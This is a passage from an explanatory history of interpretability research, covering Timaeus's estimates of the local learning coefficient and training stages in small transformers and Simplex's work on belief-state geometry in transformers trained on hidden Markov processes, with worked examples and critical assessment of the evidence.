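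The revised paper by Lau and colleagues reports results for 545 randomly built networks with about a thousand to 100 million parameters. The estimates followed Aoyagi's values closely throughout that range. They remained accurate when the researchers trained the networks by SGD, which is closer to practical use, instead of placing them at a known minimum. The researchers had to use a step size 25 times smaller for the largest networks than for the smallest, and take five times as many steps. Some runs still broke down, and only 54 of the networks were in the largest group.

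This is the best evidence that the estimator works. Its main limitation is that Lau and colleagues based their advice on settings largely on these same linear networks, where they could check the results against the right answer. The comparison is also inexact, because Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest coefficient among all the best solutions, while the experiments measured it at one solution chosen at random. They did not expect a large difference but could not rule out a large one.

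Rohan Hitchcock, a doctoral student at Melbourne, and Hoogland later turned the test into a benchmark for comparing samplers. In *From Global to Local* (2025), they used deep linear networks with 100,000 to 100 million parameters and treated typical and special solutions separately. Two variants of SGLD that adapt the step size to each parameter, as the optimizers RMSProp and Adam do, appeared to outperform the alternatives, though less clearly on the smallest networks. The experiments of 2023 and 2024 had mostly used plain SGLD, so their estimates were probably less accurate than they could have been. The benchmark also tests whether a sampler ranks networks correctly by complexity, which is all that many applications need, but it still covers only linear networks.

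For nonlinear networks of practical size, nobody knows the true coefficient. Lau and colleagues compared SGLD with a slower sampler that uses all the data and corrects its own numerical errors, on a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons. Their estimates agreed for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This suggests that using small batches adds little error, but the estimator itself could introduce the same error into both sets of results.

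Their other evidence is indirect. They trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next). Researchers already believed that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum push training towards simpler solutions, so the team could predict that the estimated LLC would fall. It did in each case, while accuracy on new images rose. The training loss could not have shown this, because it reached zero in most runs. The team removed runs with negative or runaway estimates by hand, but says they were too rare to change the curves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, uses this experiment as its example of what the LLC can reveal.

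In another test, they trained a network with 1.9 million parameters to recognize handwritten digits. As they expected, the coefficients were lower with an optimizer called entropy-SGD, which steers training toward regions of low free energy. All the estimates were around 1,000, far below half the parameter count, which is about 930,000. The estimates are therefore consistent with SLT's claim that such networks are far simpler than their size suggests, although no exact value exists to compare them with.

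Murfet had granted Skalse that a model could make a simple function hard to represent, and Lau and colleagues later built one. It has a single parameter and mixes a simple function *f*₁ with a random lookup table *f*₂:

*f*(*x*, *w*) = *w*⁸*f*₁(*x*) + (1 − *w*⁸)*f*₂(*x*).

The simple function has a coefficient of 1/2 and the lookup table 1/16, so the lookup table is easier for this model to represent. They called the example contrived and suspected that ordinary neural networks behave differently, but left that question for future work.

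*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) questions the method itself. It calls the spring ad hoc and criticizes SGLD for needing many passes through the data to settle. It proposes another measure of local volume that needs only a few samples and works far from a minimum, but acknowledges that the LLC has proved useful.

In its four-month report, Timaeus said there was a good chance that LLC estimation would scale usefully to much larger nonlinear models, and it aimed to analyse GPT-2 by the end of 2024. That year it claimed to have scaled its methods to models with billions of parameters. A successful run at that size can show that the sampler is stable and practical to run, but the estimate can't be checked against a known coefficient because none exists for such models.

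### What the toy model predicted

The toy network that Chen and colleagues studied is the only nonlinear case in these experiments where theory supplied exact coefficients and the researchers could also sample the whole posterior. The prediction that the pentagon would give way to the hexagon near 600 examples is the clearest case of SLT producing a number that an experiment could contradict. However, the prediction used more than the two main terms of the free energy formula. At these sample sizes, the loss and the learning coefficient alone would put the switch at about 445 examples, about a quarter too early. Chen and colleagues also included a constant for how far each polygon lies from the centre of the prior, which moved the switch to 601. They calculated this constant from the prior they had chosen and did not fit it to the samples, so including it does not undermine the successful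 prediction.

The researchers proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis for SGD training only after seeing the pattern it describes. They also arranged the runs to make transitions easy to observe. In one set, training started close to a four-sided polygon so that it would pass through several high-loss solutions. In the other, 400 runs started from posterior samples for only 100 examples. The runs therefore show that transitions can happen and what they look like, but not how often they would happen from an ordinary random start.

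For the most singular polygons, the estimator gave negative values, which are impossible for a true learning coefficient. Chen and colleagues had used the same settings for every point because they couldn't know in advance where training would go. The estimates still ranked the solutions correctly from simplest to most complex.

### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues applied the method to transformers in a paper first titled *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*. In-context learning is using earlier parts of an input to better predict later parts. They trained a language model of about 3 million parameters with two layers of attention heads, a design already known to form induction circuits. They also trained a model of about 50,000 parameters on artificial regression problems. In each problem, the model saw pairs of inputs and outputs that followed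 a hidden linear rule and had to predict the next output.

They estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, smoothed the resulting curve, and marked a stage boundary wherever it levelled off. They looked for changes in each model's behaviour and internal structure only after marking these boundaries.

| Model | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Learns which token tends to follow which |
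| Language | 900–6,500 | Starts using token positions and learns common short sequences |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Forms the heads that attend to the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads and learns in context |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learns the best guess that ignores the examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to infer the rule from the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs, and many normalization weights fall to zero |
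| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | The same collapse continues and spreads to earlier layers |

Each model also had a final stage in which the researchers found no significant change. They repeated both experiments with five random seeds. The regression model went through the same five stages every time. The language model always went through the same first four stages, but in three of the five runs its last stage split further.

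The main prediction, that points where the LLC levels off would separate meaningful periods of training, held fairly well. In the regression model, curvature measures based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, missed three of the four boundaries between periods, which suggests that the LLC estimates capture more than curvature. Two of the four boundaries were clear from the loss alone. The language model's loss curve did not clearly show its boundaries, so the LLC added information there.

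SLT did not predict what would change in each stage. Hoogland and colleagues found the changes with separate measurements, several of them designed around the already known induction circuit. Searching enough measurements will probably turn up a change in any given period, and the team did not test how often arbitrary boundaries would have matched just as well. The boundaries also depend on checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the use of a logarithmic time scale, and the threshold for calling the curve flat. The agreement across seeds shows that the stages are repeatable, but not that they are the natural divisions of training.

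The experiment offers some evidence on Samin's worry that networks begin building an algorithm well before it affects their performance. In the language model, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to work together during the second stage, before any change in outputs or attention patterns was measurable. The team already knew these heads' later roles when examining them, so the result shows that early signs exist but not that a monitor would have recognized them. Computing time would also matter for monitoring. The main estimates for the language model took about 200 hours on a high-end graphics processor, although shorter runs on Google's specialized chips took about two hours.

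The LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, but a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues found that the estimates were still stable if the spring was strong enough, and they called the reason an open problem. They also left open whether changes in the landscape cause changes in the network. The word "Drives" in the paper's title suggests that they do, but another version of the title uses "and" instead.

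### When is a stage a phase transition?

The original agenda included the conjecture that most of the sudden changes researchers loosely called phase transitions were phase transitions in SLT's sense, but Chen and colleagues wrote that the formal status of these changes was still unclear.

After the transformer experiments, Timaeus began to use the term "developmental stages" instead, following developmental biologists. It explained that the transitions it had found were consistent with Bayesian phase transitions but were not necessarily fast when measured in training steps. The fourth stage of the regression model, for example, lasted 194,000 steps. The new term is more accurate but makes the idea harder to test, because a stage is now whatever lies between two flat parts of the LLC curve, and any curve that rises, levels off and falls will have stages.

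It is also doubtful that some of the stages are consistent with Bayesian transitions. A Bayesian transition to a better fit normally raises the LLC, but the estimated LLC fell in the third stage of the language model and the third and fourth stages of the regression model. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged that no existing theory of how networks develop accounts for this. They pointed out that a lower LLC at the same loss would also reduce the free energy, but the regression model was still improving on typical inputs during those two stages.

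The analysis by Chen and colleagues shows that if a later solution has a lower loss, coefficient and constant term than an earlier one, its free energy is lower for any number of examples. The Bayesian learner then never prefers the earlier solution, so there is no transition between them. A transition could still occur if the constant term favoured the earlier solution, but nobody had calculated that term for these transformers or sampled their posteriors. The evidence that learning in transformers follows SLT's phase transitions was therefore much weaker than the evidence for repeatable stages.

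The change of term also weakens part of the safety argument. Wentworth had valued phase transitions because they are when a network's past behaviour stops being a guide to its future. A stage that lasts for hundreds of thousands of steps may give developers enough time to notice where the network is heading, with or without SLT. Timaeus no longer expected all structure to form in discrete stages. It concluded that enough important structure does to make its approach viable but, as before, did not specify how much would be enough.

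### Measuring one part of a network at a time

A single LLC for a whole network can show when something changes but not where. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) restricts the measurement in two ways. The weight-refined LLC lets the sampler change only the weights of one component, such as an attention head. The data-refined LLC measures the loss on a different set of texts, such as computer code. Researchers can combine the two to ask how much information one head holds about one kind of text.

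In the same kind of two-layer language model, the team tracked the weight-refined LLC of each of the 16 heads through training and used a standard algorithm to group the curves by shape. The groups matched the heads' roles, which the team had identified separately by looking at what the heads attend to. Heads with a low coefficient tended to follow simple rules such as induction or matching brackets. Those with a high coefficient tended to memorize many multigrams, which are common sets of tokens that may have other tokens between them.

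Wang and colleagues had expected heads to differ in complexity, but said it was not obvious in advance how complexity would relate to their roles. The match is therefore a discovery, and would need to be tested on other models to count as a successful prediction. The classification is also uneven, since previous-token, current-token and induction heads each have a definition, while all the others are called "multigram heads" because removing them tends to make the model worse at predicting multigrams.

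For code, the team used what each type of head does to predict how its coefficient would change. Code is full of repeated names and syntax, so induction heads should have a higher coefficient on code than on the general training text. Multigram heads that had specialized in phrases uncommon in code should have a lower one. Both predictions held. The two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on general text, but one had a much higher coefficient on code. The team inferred that this head had specialized in patterns typical of code. They could check this with another method, removing each head in turn to see which predictions worsened most. The examples most affected by removing that head contained more punctuation and special characters, though the team judged this partly by reading selected examples.

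Wang and colleagues could not guarantee the accuracy of any estimate in a transformer, so they relied only on the order of the heads, which they had reason to think was correct. This was reasonable given the results in linear networks and the toy model, although nobody had verified the order in a transformer either.

Another prediction led them to the new circuit that Hoogland later described to Filan. They suspected that heads in different layers start to cooperate on complicated multigrams during the language model's third stage, and that this displaces what the heads had learned about simpler ones. To test this, they generated text with a one-layer transformer, which can predict only the simpler kind, and measured each head's coefficient on that text. As they expected, these coefficients began to fall behind the ones for ordinary text at around the third stage. They had not expected the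 first-layer multigram heads to be among those with the largest relative drop, and this pointed them towards the circuit. The LLC of the whole language model also fell during the third stage, and this had not been explained. Hoogland and colleagues had guessed that interaction between heads might be responsible. Such cooperation is a plausible cause, but neither paper shows that it caused the fall.

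## 2024: computational mechanics and the founding of Simplex

Timaeus could not fully check its estimates of the learning coefficient in transformers, because nobody knows the true value. The founders of Simplex avoided this problem by generating training data from random processes simple enough that they could calculate exactly what a perfect predictor would need to track.

### A hidden process and its observer

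Computational mechanics grew out of the study of chaos, where even exact laws of motion allow prediction only for a limited time. Riechers told Filan that the name distinguishes it from statistical mechanics, which derives the properties of matter from how random its parts are. Computational mechanics studies how a system's past produces its future. Its guiding rule is that a predictor should treat two pasts as the same if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. When Filan asked what this adds to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, Riechers answered that the theory identifies what a predictor should hold beliefs about.

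The data in these experiments come from a hidden Markov model (HMM), which has a set of states. At each step, the HMM emits a symbol and either moves to a new state or stays where it is, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the symbols but never the states. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example called the zero-one-random process. It cycles through three states, always emitting 0 from the first, always emitting 1 from the second, and emitting 0 or 1 with equal probability from the third.

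An observer who knows these rules but has seen no symbols yet assigns each state a probability of one third. Suppose the first symbol is 1. It came either from the second state, which always emits 1, or from the third, which does so half the time. The process has since moved to its next state, so the observer now assigns a probability of two thirds to the third state and one third to the first. If another 1 follows, it must have come from the third state, so the process is now in the first, and the observer always knows the state from then on. Each of these probability distributions over the hidden states is a belief state.

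The same calculation works for any HMM. For each symbol *x*, let T(*x*) be a matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that the process, when in state *i*, emits *x* and moves to state *j*. If the observer's belief is a row of probabilities η, the belief after seeing *x* is

η′ = ηT(*x*) / (sum of the entries of ηT(*x*)).

The multiplication gives, for each state, the probability of seeing *x* and ending there. These probabilities sum to the probability the observer had given to *x*, and dividing each by that sum makes the new belief add up to one. The starting belief is the share of time the process spends in each state over the long run.

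The mixed-state presentation maps every belief the observer can reach, along with the symbol that causes each move between beliefs and the probability of that move. For zero-one-random, the map has seven beliefs. Four are temporary, and in the other three the observer is certain of the state. The map is itself an HMM whose states are beliefs, and it is usually larger than the HMM that produced the data. Shai told Filan that this changed how he thought about the brain. Neuroscientists in his field assumed that once the brain had a model of how its inputs arise, predicting them was a minor further step.

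Infinitely many HMMs can produce the same stream of symbols, so the symbols alone don't reveal which one a researcher used. Shai and colleagues write that every process nonetheless has one standard representation, defined by the probabilities of all possible futures, which corresponds to a minimal HMM. They expected a network trained on the symbols to learn the belief states of this minimal HMM.

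### Two symbols of Mess3 by hand

The main experiment uses Mess3, a process that Marzen, a physicist and co-author of the paper, had defined in earlier work with Crutchfield. It has three states and three symbols, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability *x* = 0.05. It then emits a symbol, with probabilities that depend on the new state. State 1 emits A with probability α = 0.85, and B and C with probability 0.075 each. State 2 favours B in the same way, and state 3 favours C.

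Multiplying the two kinds of probability gives the matrices in the paper. The matrices for A and B appear side by side here, with one row for each state the process may be leaving.

| Leaving | T(A): to state 1 | T(A): to state 2 | T(A): to state 3 | T(B): to state 1 | T(B): to state 2 | T(B): to state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 |
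| State 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 | 0.765 | 0.00375 |
| State 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 |

The first entry of T(A), for example, is 0.9 × 0.85.

The observer starts with (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the first symbol is A, multiplying by T(A) gives (0.2833, 0.025, 0.025). These numbers add up to one third, and dividing by that gives (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the next symbol is B, multiplying by T(B) gives

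- state 1: 0.85 × 0.0675 + 0.075 × 0.00375 + 0.075 × 0.00375 = 0.0579
- state 2: 0.85 × 0.0425 + 0.075 × 0.765 + 0.075 × 0.0425 = 0.0967
- state 3: 0.85 × 0.00375 + 0.075 × 0.00375 + 0.075 × 0.0675 = 0.0085

The total is 0.1632, so the observer had given B a probability of about one in six. Dividing by the total gives a belief of about (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). The table below covers a few other short sequences.

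| Symbols seen | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Probability that A comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.674 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.756 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 | 0.348 |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 | 0.504 |
| A, A, B | 0.540 | 0.423 | 0.037 | 0.469 |

The observer's belief depends on the order of the symbols and on older symbols as well as the latest one. After an A and then a B, the observer thinks state 2 is most likely, but after two As and then a B, the evidence for state 1 still outweighs the B.

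### Why the beliefs form a fractal

Three probabilities that add up to one can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents complete ignorance. Each symbol moves the points by its own rule. After an A, the probability of state 1 is at least 0.374, even if the observer had been certain of a different state. The rule for A therefore squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller one near the corner for state 1. The rules for B and C do the same at the other two corners.

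The three smaller triangles leave a hole around the centre, where every probability is below 0.374, so no belief can fall there after the first symbol. The next symbol squeezes the whole figure, including this hole, towards one of the corners. Repeating this produces copies within copies, each with its own hole. The rules also distort the copies, which overlap slightly along the edges, but the same pattern recurs at smaller scales, making the shape a fractal. A perfect predictor of Mess3 needs infinitely many beliefs, even though Mess3 generates its symbols with only three states.

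Riechers told Filan that a fractal generally appears when someone who knows the current state and sees the next symbol would still be unsure of the new state, as in Mess3. In zero-one-random, knowing the current state and the next symbol is enough to determine the new state, so there are only a few beliefs.

### Looking for the fractal in a transformer

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol of Mess3. It had four layers with one attention head each, a residual stream of 64 numbers, and a context window of ten symbols. They then ran every possible sequence through it, recorded the residual stream after the last layer, and calculated the true belief for each sequence with the update formula. They used linear regression to fit a probe that predicted the belief from the activations.

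When they plotted the probe's output, it closely resembled the predicted fractal. The mean squared error was 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02 for probabilities from 0 to 1. It was 0.0003 when they read the activations after the network's final normalization step.

They ran several checks. Early in training, the probe found only a blurred shape, which sharpened as the probe's error and the network's loss fell. A probe fitted to 20 percent of the data worked about as well on the other 80 percent. When they shuffled which sequence belonged to which point of the fractal, the probe placed everything at the centre of the triangle. They repeated the last two checks 1,000 times with different random choices.

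These checks are convincing evidence that the network came to encode the beliefs during training and that the probe did not create the pattern. Overfitting was never very likely, because there are 59,049 sequences of ten symbols and the probe has only 65 adjustable numbers for each probability. But the fractal is less surprising than it looks, because the beliefs themselves have that shape, and any network that encodes the three probabilities linearly and accurately will show it. Its smallest details are still useful evidence, because they depend on symbols several places back, and a network that tracked only the latest one or two could not reproduce them.

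### Different beliefs, same next token

Mess3 cannot show whether the network represents more than it needs to predict the next symbol. The probability that A comes next is 0.114 + 0.659 × (the probability of state 1), and the same formula holds for B and C with their own states. A plot of the next-symbol predictions would therefore be the same fractal at about two thirds of the size. A network that kept only these predictions could pass the test.

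This matters because Shai claimed, in the April 2024 forum post that first announced the result, that transformers track differences in the whole expected future. The post has the same title as the paper and describes only one experiment, Mess3, in detail. When Shai reviewed the post about 600 days later, he wrote that he should have included a second process, random-random-XOR, which tests the claim more directly. The paper does include it.

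The zero-one-random process shows what such a test requires. Three observers can hold different beliefs about its current state and still expect 0 and 1 equally as the next symbol. One has seen nothing, one has seen 1 then 0 and is split evenly between the first two states, and one has seen 0 then 1 and is certain of the third state. The certain observer knows that the symbol after next will be 0, while the evenly split observer gives that a probability of one quarter.

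Random-random-XOR emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Its minimal HMM has five states, and in three of them even an observer who knows the state cannot predict the next bit. A perfect predictor has 36 possible beliefs about the state, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit.

Shai and colleagues could not find these beliefs properly in any single layer, including the last. They found them by joining the activations of all the layers into one long vector and fitting the probe to that. The distances between the beliefs as placed by the probe closely matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect), but matched the distances between next-bit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).

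This is good evidence that the network's activations contain more than the next prediction, but the two R² values add little. The researchers fitted the probe to reproduce the true beliefs, so a high match with them mostly shows that the fit worked. Given that fit, the low match with the predictions largely reflects the process itself. The joined vector also gives the probe at least four times as many numbers to work with, and ten bits allow only 1,024 full sequences. The paper describes the shuffled and held-out checks only for Mess3, although they would have been more useful here.

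Shai told Filan that they had not been looking for this spread across layers, but the theory explained it afterwards. No attention follows the last layer, so nothing stored there can reach later positions. Distinctions that do not affect the next bit are therefore useless there, and the network can drop them. Filan wondered whether the last layer held the information needed to predict the next token, and the layer before it held the information for the token after that. Riechers thought this was too simple, since the network could then predict no further ahead than its number of layers. He also did not know why the network would drop the distinctions when it did not have to. The explanation also does not cover the earlier layers, each of which contains only part of the structure.

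### Does a good predictor have to do this anyway?

A sceptic could say that the experiment had only one possible outcome. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates a single internal state. A 2001 result by Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield implies that such a network can predict the next token as well as possible only if that state contains everything needed to predict the entire future. As Riechers explained the intuition to Filan, a network that merges two situations because they predict the same next token loses information it will need when their futures diverge.

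Shai and colleagues say the implication is much less obvious for transformers. A transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens in its context, so it could ignore a distinction now and work it out later. The random-random-XOR result could therefore have turned out differently. The Mess3 result was much more predictable, because the network has to produce the next-symbol probabilities, and those determine the belief.

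The theory did not require the beliefs to be linearly readable. Rick Goldstein, who took part in a hackathon on the new research, built a transformer by hand that solves random-random-XOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite his network as evidence that their finding was not trivial. Shai told Filan that he had no good explanation for the linearity, and Riechers had expected the shape to be at least stretched.

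The most striking part of the result supported a guess that transformers store this information linearly, which did not come from computational mechanics. A failed probe would not have refuted the theory, because a network can also store the same information nonlinearly. The experiment is better evidence that the theory is useful for studying transformers than that it is true of them.

### Presence and use

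The probe showed that the beliefs were present, but Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the network computes them by anything like Bayesian updating. They also did not alter the activations to see whether the predictions changed accordingly.

Shai had examined how the network builds the fractal in Mess3, and described it to Filan. The input layer places the three symbols at the corners of a triangle. The first attention layer spreads its points over a filled triangle, and adding this to the residual stream gives three triangles arranged in a triangle. The next component stretches them towards the final shape, and later layers add more holes. This makes it plausible that the network constructs the beliefs step by step, but it only describes activations and does not identify the mechanism. In its 2024 funding proposal, Simplex listed a causal test among the highlights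 of the hackathon but did not give the result. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues later studied how attention could carry out such belief updates in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025).

### Small, known worlds

The processes in the paper have three to five states and two or three symbols, whereas a modern language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens. The network trained on at least 64 million sequences, so it had seen the common ones many times. The experiment is therefore a clean test of what a nearly perfect predictor contains, but it provides little evidence about networks that have to generalize from limited data.

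Size also creates a problem in principle, because a set of beliefs over *N* states generally needs *N* − 1 dimensions. Beliefs over three states form a flat triangle, which fits easily into 64 dimensions. Shai told Filan that the minimal HMM for all internet text would have far more states than the residual stream of the largest model has dimensions. Real models must therefore compress their beliefs, and in 2024 the theory explained little about how they do so. Shai and colleagues raise the same problem for board games such as Othello, where each board position would be a separate belief.

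The method depends on knowing the true beliefs, and nobody can calculate them for ordinary language. Shai and colleagues point out that an HMM can in principle produce any set of token sequences if it can have infinitely many states and change over time. To produce correctly matched brackets, for example, it needs an infinite chain of states to count the open ones. The framework therefore applies to any language model, but its general form rules out very little, and specific predictions require knowing more about the data.

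Mess3 and random-random-XOR are also unusually regular. Their statistics don't change over time, and any long enough sample shows the full range of the process's behavior. Text lacks the second property, because a novel and a legal contract follow different patterns however long they are. Shai and colleagues still expected fractal-like structure in networks trained on language, since those networks would also update beliefs repeatedly, but they left a rigorous argument and the experiments for later work.

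The first extensions were encouraging but still involved small models. Another hackathon participant, Keenan Pepper, found the same geometry in recurrent networks trained on the paper's processes, as expected from the 2001 result. According to Simplex, a further project found that networks with too little capacity represent a coarser version of the beliefs. The second finding was more informative because all large language models face some version of that limit.

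### How the founders came together

Gietelink Oldenziel, who also co-founded Timaeus and is one of the paper's five authors, connected the founders. He met Shai at a rationalist event around 2022, where a conversation about rats and data compression prompted Shai to tell him about computational mechanics. He later wrote to Riechers, unprompted, to say that the theory was the answer to AI safety. Riechers told Filan that he thought this sounded crazy, but he was already worried about AI and agreed to hear Gietelink Oldenziel out.

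The physicist and the neuroscientist both doubted that computational mechanics applied to transformers, because it describes systems that change over time, while a transformer passes its input through a fixed series of layers without a loop. They realized that the relevant kind of time was the position in the text. As a transformer processes more of a text, it gains evidence about what kind of text it is and what should follow, just as the observer of an HMM does.

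Shai had a doctorate from Caltech and was working at Stanford. After a frustrating day in the laboratory, he contacted Marzen, and the four began looking for ways to apply the theory to neural networks. Riechers was about to take a university post in Spain. Shai taught him how transformers work. Both were still in academia and did this research on the side until early results persuaded Riechers to commit to it fully.

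AI safety organizations helped them leave their university careers. A Lightspeed Grant funded the first work. Shai then continued the research as an affiliate of PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems), an AI safety organization where the fifth author, Lucas Teixeira, also worked. Riechers joined MATS at the beginning of 2024. He had wondered whether the programme was too junior for him, but found that it taught him the machine learning he lacked.

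Shai and Riechers received seed funding for Simplex just before Shai published his post, which described one experiment with a very small network. The paper followed in May, and in June they ran the hackathon with PIBBSS and Apart, another AI safety organization. Eight teams took part. Shai and colleagues presented the paper in December at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. In his later review, Shai wrote that Simplex's ability to raise more money and attract people had depended heavily on the post.

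### The research plan

Simplex set out a two-year plan to stress-test its approach, create rigorous benchmarks for AI safety techniques, and develop a science of AI cognitive abilities.

The stress tests were to use data more like language, while keeping enough control to calculate what a good predictor should know. One step was to combine several separate processes, so that a network would have to infer both which process it was reading and that process's current state. Riechers told Filan that for such data the theory predicts how uncertainty about the next token falls as the context grows. The decline should generally follow a power law, and he said experiments supported this. Another step was to train transformers on a selection of Wikipedia articles. This would be a harder test, but the team would need a new way to judge success because they would not know what beliefs a good predictor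 of that text should hold.

The benchmarks were meant mainly for sparse autoencoders. If researchers know the beliefs that a network must represent, they can compare the features an autoencoder finds against them. Riechers's working hypothesis was that features are short descriptions that help pick out a belief, and Simplex did not claim that the two are the same. Until someone established how they are related, a poor score could mean that the benchmark was measuring the wrong thing.

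Simplex made the last part conditional on its research bet succeeding. It hoped to give exact definitions of abilities such as in-context learning, generalization and abstraction, and proposed an experiment on abstraction. One process emits A, then B, then either at random, and repeats. Another follows the same pattern with X and Y. A network could learn each process separately without representing that they share a structure. Researchers would check by testing it on sequences that follow the pattern but mix all four symbols, which had never appeared together in its training.

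The theory also suggests that each process should have its own belief geometry in the network's residual stream. The two shapes should line up if the network has learned the pattern the processes share, and otherwise may lie in unrelated directions. Shai suspected that a shortage of space might cause abstraction by forcing a network to store similar structures on top of each other. He told Filan that he had worked the same way when he was a neuroscientist, finding the simplest task that involved an ability, training a rat to do it, and studying the rat's brain while it performed the task.

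## 2025 to 2026: Simplex extends belief-state geometry beyond its first example

In 2024, Simplex's founders found belief states in a small transformer trained on Mess3, their three-state test process. They did not know how the network computed the belief states, how a network would store beliefs about a world with far more states than its residual stream has dimensions, or whether models trained on ordinary text contain anything similar. Simplex's papers from 2025 and early 2026 made progress on the first two questions, using artificial data. Outside researchers, one of whom had Simplex's support, did most of the published work on the third.

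### How attention approximates a belief update

Bayesian updating goes one step at a time, because an observer needs the belief after the first symbol to work out the belief after the second. An attention head handles all the earlier positions at once, multiplying a vector from each position by a weight and adding the results. In the first layer, each vector can depend only on the symbol at its position and the position itself. Piotrowski and colleagues worked out what a belief update would look like under this restriction.

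Their answer treats every symbol as a separate piece of evidence. It begins with the belief π of an observer who has seen nothing. For each symbol, it then adds the amount by which that symbol alone would change the belief about the current state:

belief ≈ π + Σₛ [P(current state | symbol at position *s*) − π].

They call this a constrained belief update. In Mess3, the effect of a symbol shrinks by the same factor with every step. If the process moves to each of the other two states with probability *x*, the factor is 1 − 3*x*.

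In one of their experiments, *x* was 0.15 and each state emitted its favoured symbol with probability 0.6, which makes the factor 0.55. A single A raises the probability of state 1 from 0.333 to 0.600. Its contribution is therefore 0.267 when it is the latest symbol, 0.147 one step later, and 0.081 two steps later. The table compares this method's probability of state 1 with the exact value.

| Symbols seen | Constrained update | Exact Bayesian update |
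|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| A, B | 0.347 | 0.316 |
| A, A | 0.747 | 0.735 |
| A, A, A | 0.827 | 0.788 |
| ten As | 0.924 | 0.818 |

The approximation is good for short sequences but overshoots when a symbol repeats, because it counts each new A in full even though the earlier As had already made another A likely.

Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on Mess3 and looked at the residual stream after attention, before the layer's second component had acted. They found a fractal that closely matched the shape the constrained update produces, not the fractal of true beliefs. The second component then stretched it into the true belief geometry. They visualized the activations with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which activations vary most. PCA uses no information about the beliefs, so it is less likely than a fitted probe to produce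 the expected shape by itself.

The match was close when the favoured symbol had a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and became worse outside that range. The approximation is less accurate when symbols are very informative. With the settings of the 2024 experiment, for example, it would give state 3 a probability of about −0.15 after an A followed by a B.

The team also checked the network's weights. They had noticed that attention fell by a factor of about 1 − 3*x* with each step back, almost regardless of the symbols, so they assumed that the head performs a constrained update. The decay is therefore not an independent prediction, but they derived and tested other consequences of the assumption. Vectors that the head takes from positions with the same symbol should all point the same way, and their lengths should be inversely proportional to the attention they receive from the next position.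 The embeddings of the symbols should be parallel to these vectors. The trained networks matched these predictions, except that the first two embeddings had the wrong length.

A more demanding test used values of *x* above one third. The process is then less likely to stay in its current state than to move to either one of the other two, so an A is evidence against state 1 at the next step and weaker evidence for it at the step after that. The corrections therefore alternate in sign, which a single attention head can't reproduce because attention weights can't be negative. As the theory predicted, transformers with one head learned an incomplete version of the geometry and made worse predictions. With two heads, one supplied the positive corrections and the other the negative ones, as the equations require.

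This work explains much of how the network computes its beliefs, but only for one layer and one family of processes. The team notes that the correspondence breaks down when the first layer has many heads, and it did not describe mathematically how the second component stretches. Attention in Mess3 also depends almost entirely on distance, while in language models it often depends on content, as in the induction circuit. Piotrowski did the research at MATS. Filan, who had interviewed Simplex's founders on his podcast, managed the project and advised on the writing. The machine learning conference ICML accepted the paper in 2025.

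### Inferring which source is active

Every Mess3 sequence comes from the same process, but a language model trains on text from many sources. Simplex's progress report on its work since 2024 gives the examples of Reddit, Wikipedia and Python code. To predict well, a model has to infer both which kind of source it is reading and the current state of that source. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) argues that this inference explains much of why models predict better as they read more of a text.

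Their simplest case is a bag of biased coins. For each training sequence, the computer draws one coin and flips it repeatedly. With 29 coins, the probabilities of heads are 1/30, 2/30 and so on up to 29/30. Once the coin is known, earlier flips don't help predict the next one, so context is useful only for identifying the coin.

If the bag holds only a few coins, a good predictor soon works out which one it is seeing, and its excess loss (the loss above that of someone who knows the coin) falls exponentially. If there are many coins, neighbouring ones are hard to tell apart, and the average excess loss falls as a power law instead. As the number of coins goes to infinity, the excess after ℓ flips approaches

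1/(2ℓ),

or about 0.05 after 10 flips and 0.005 after 100. Doubling the context halves what remains. Watanabe's theorem that the error of a Bayesian learner approaches λ/*n* gives the same number, since a coin has one parameter and a learning coefficient of 1/2.

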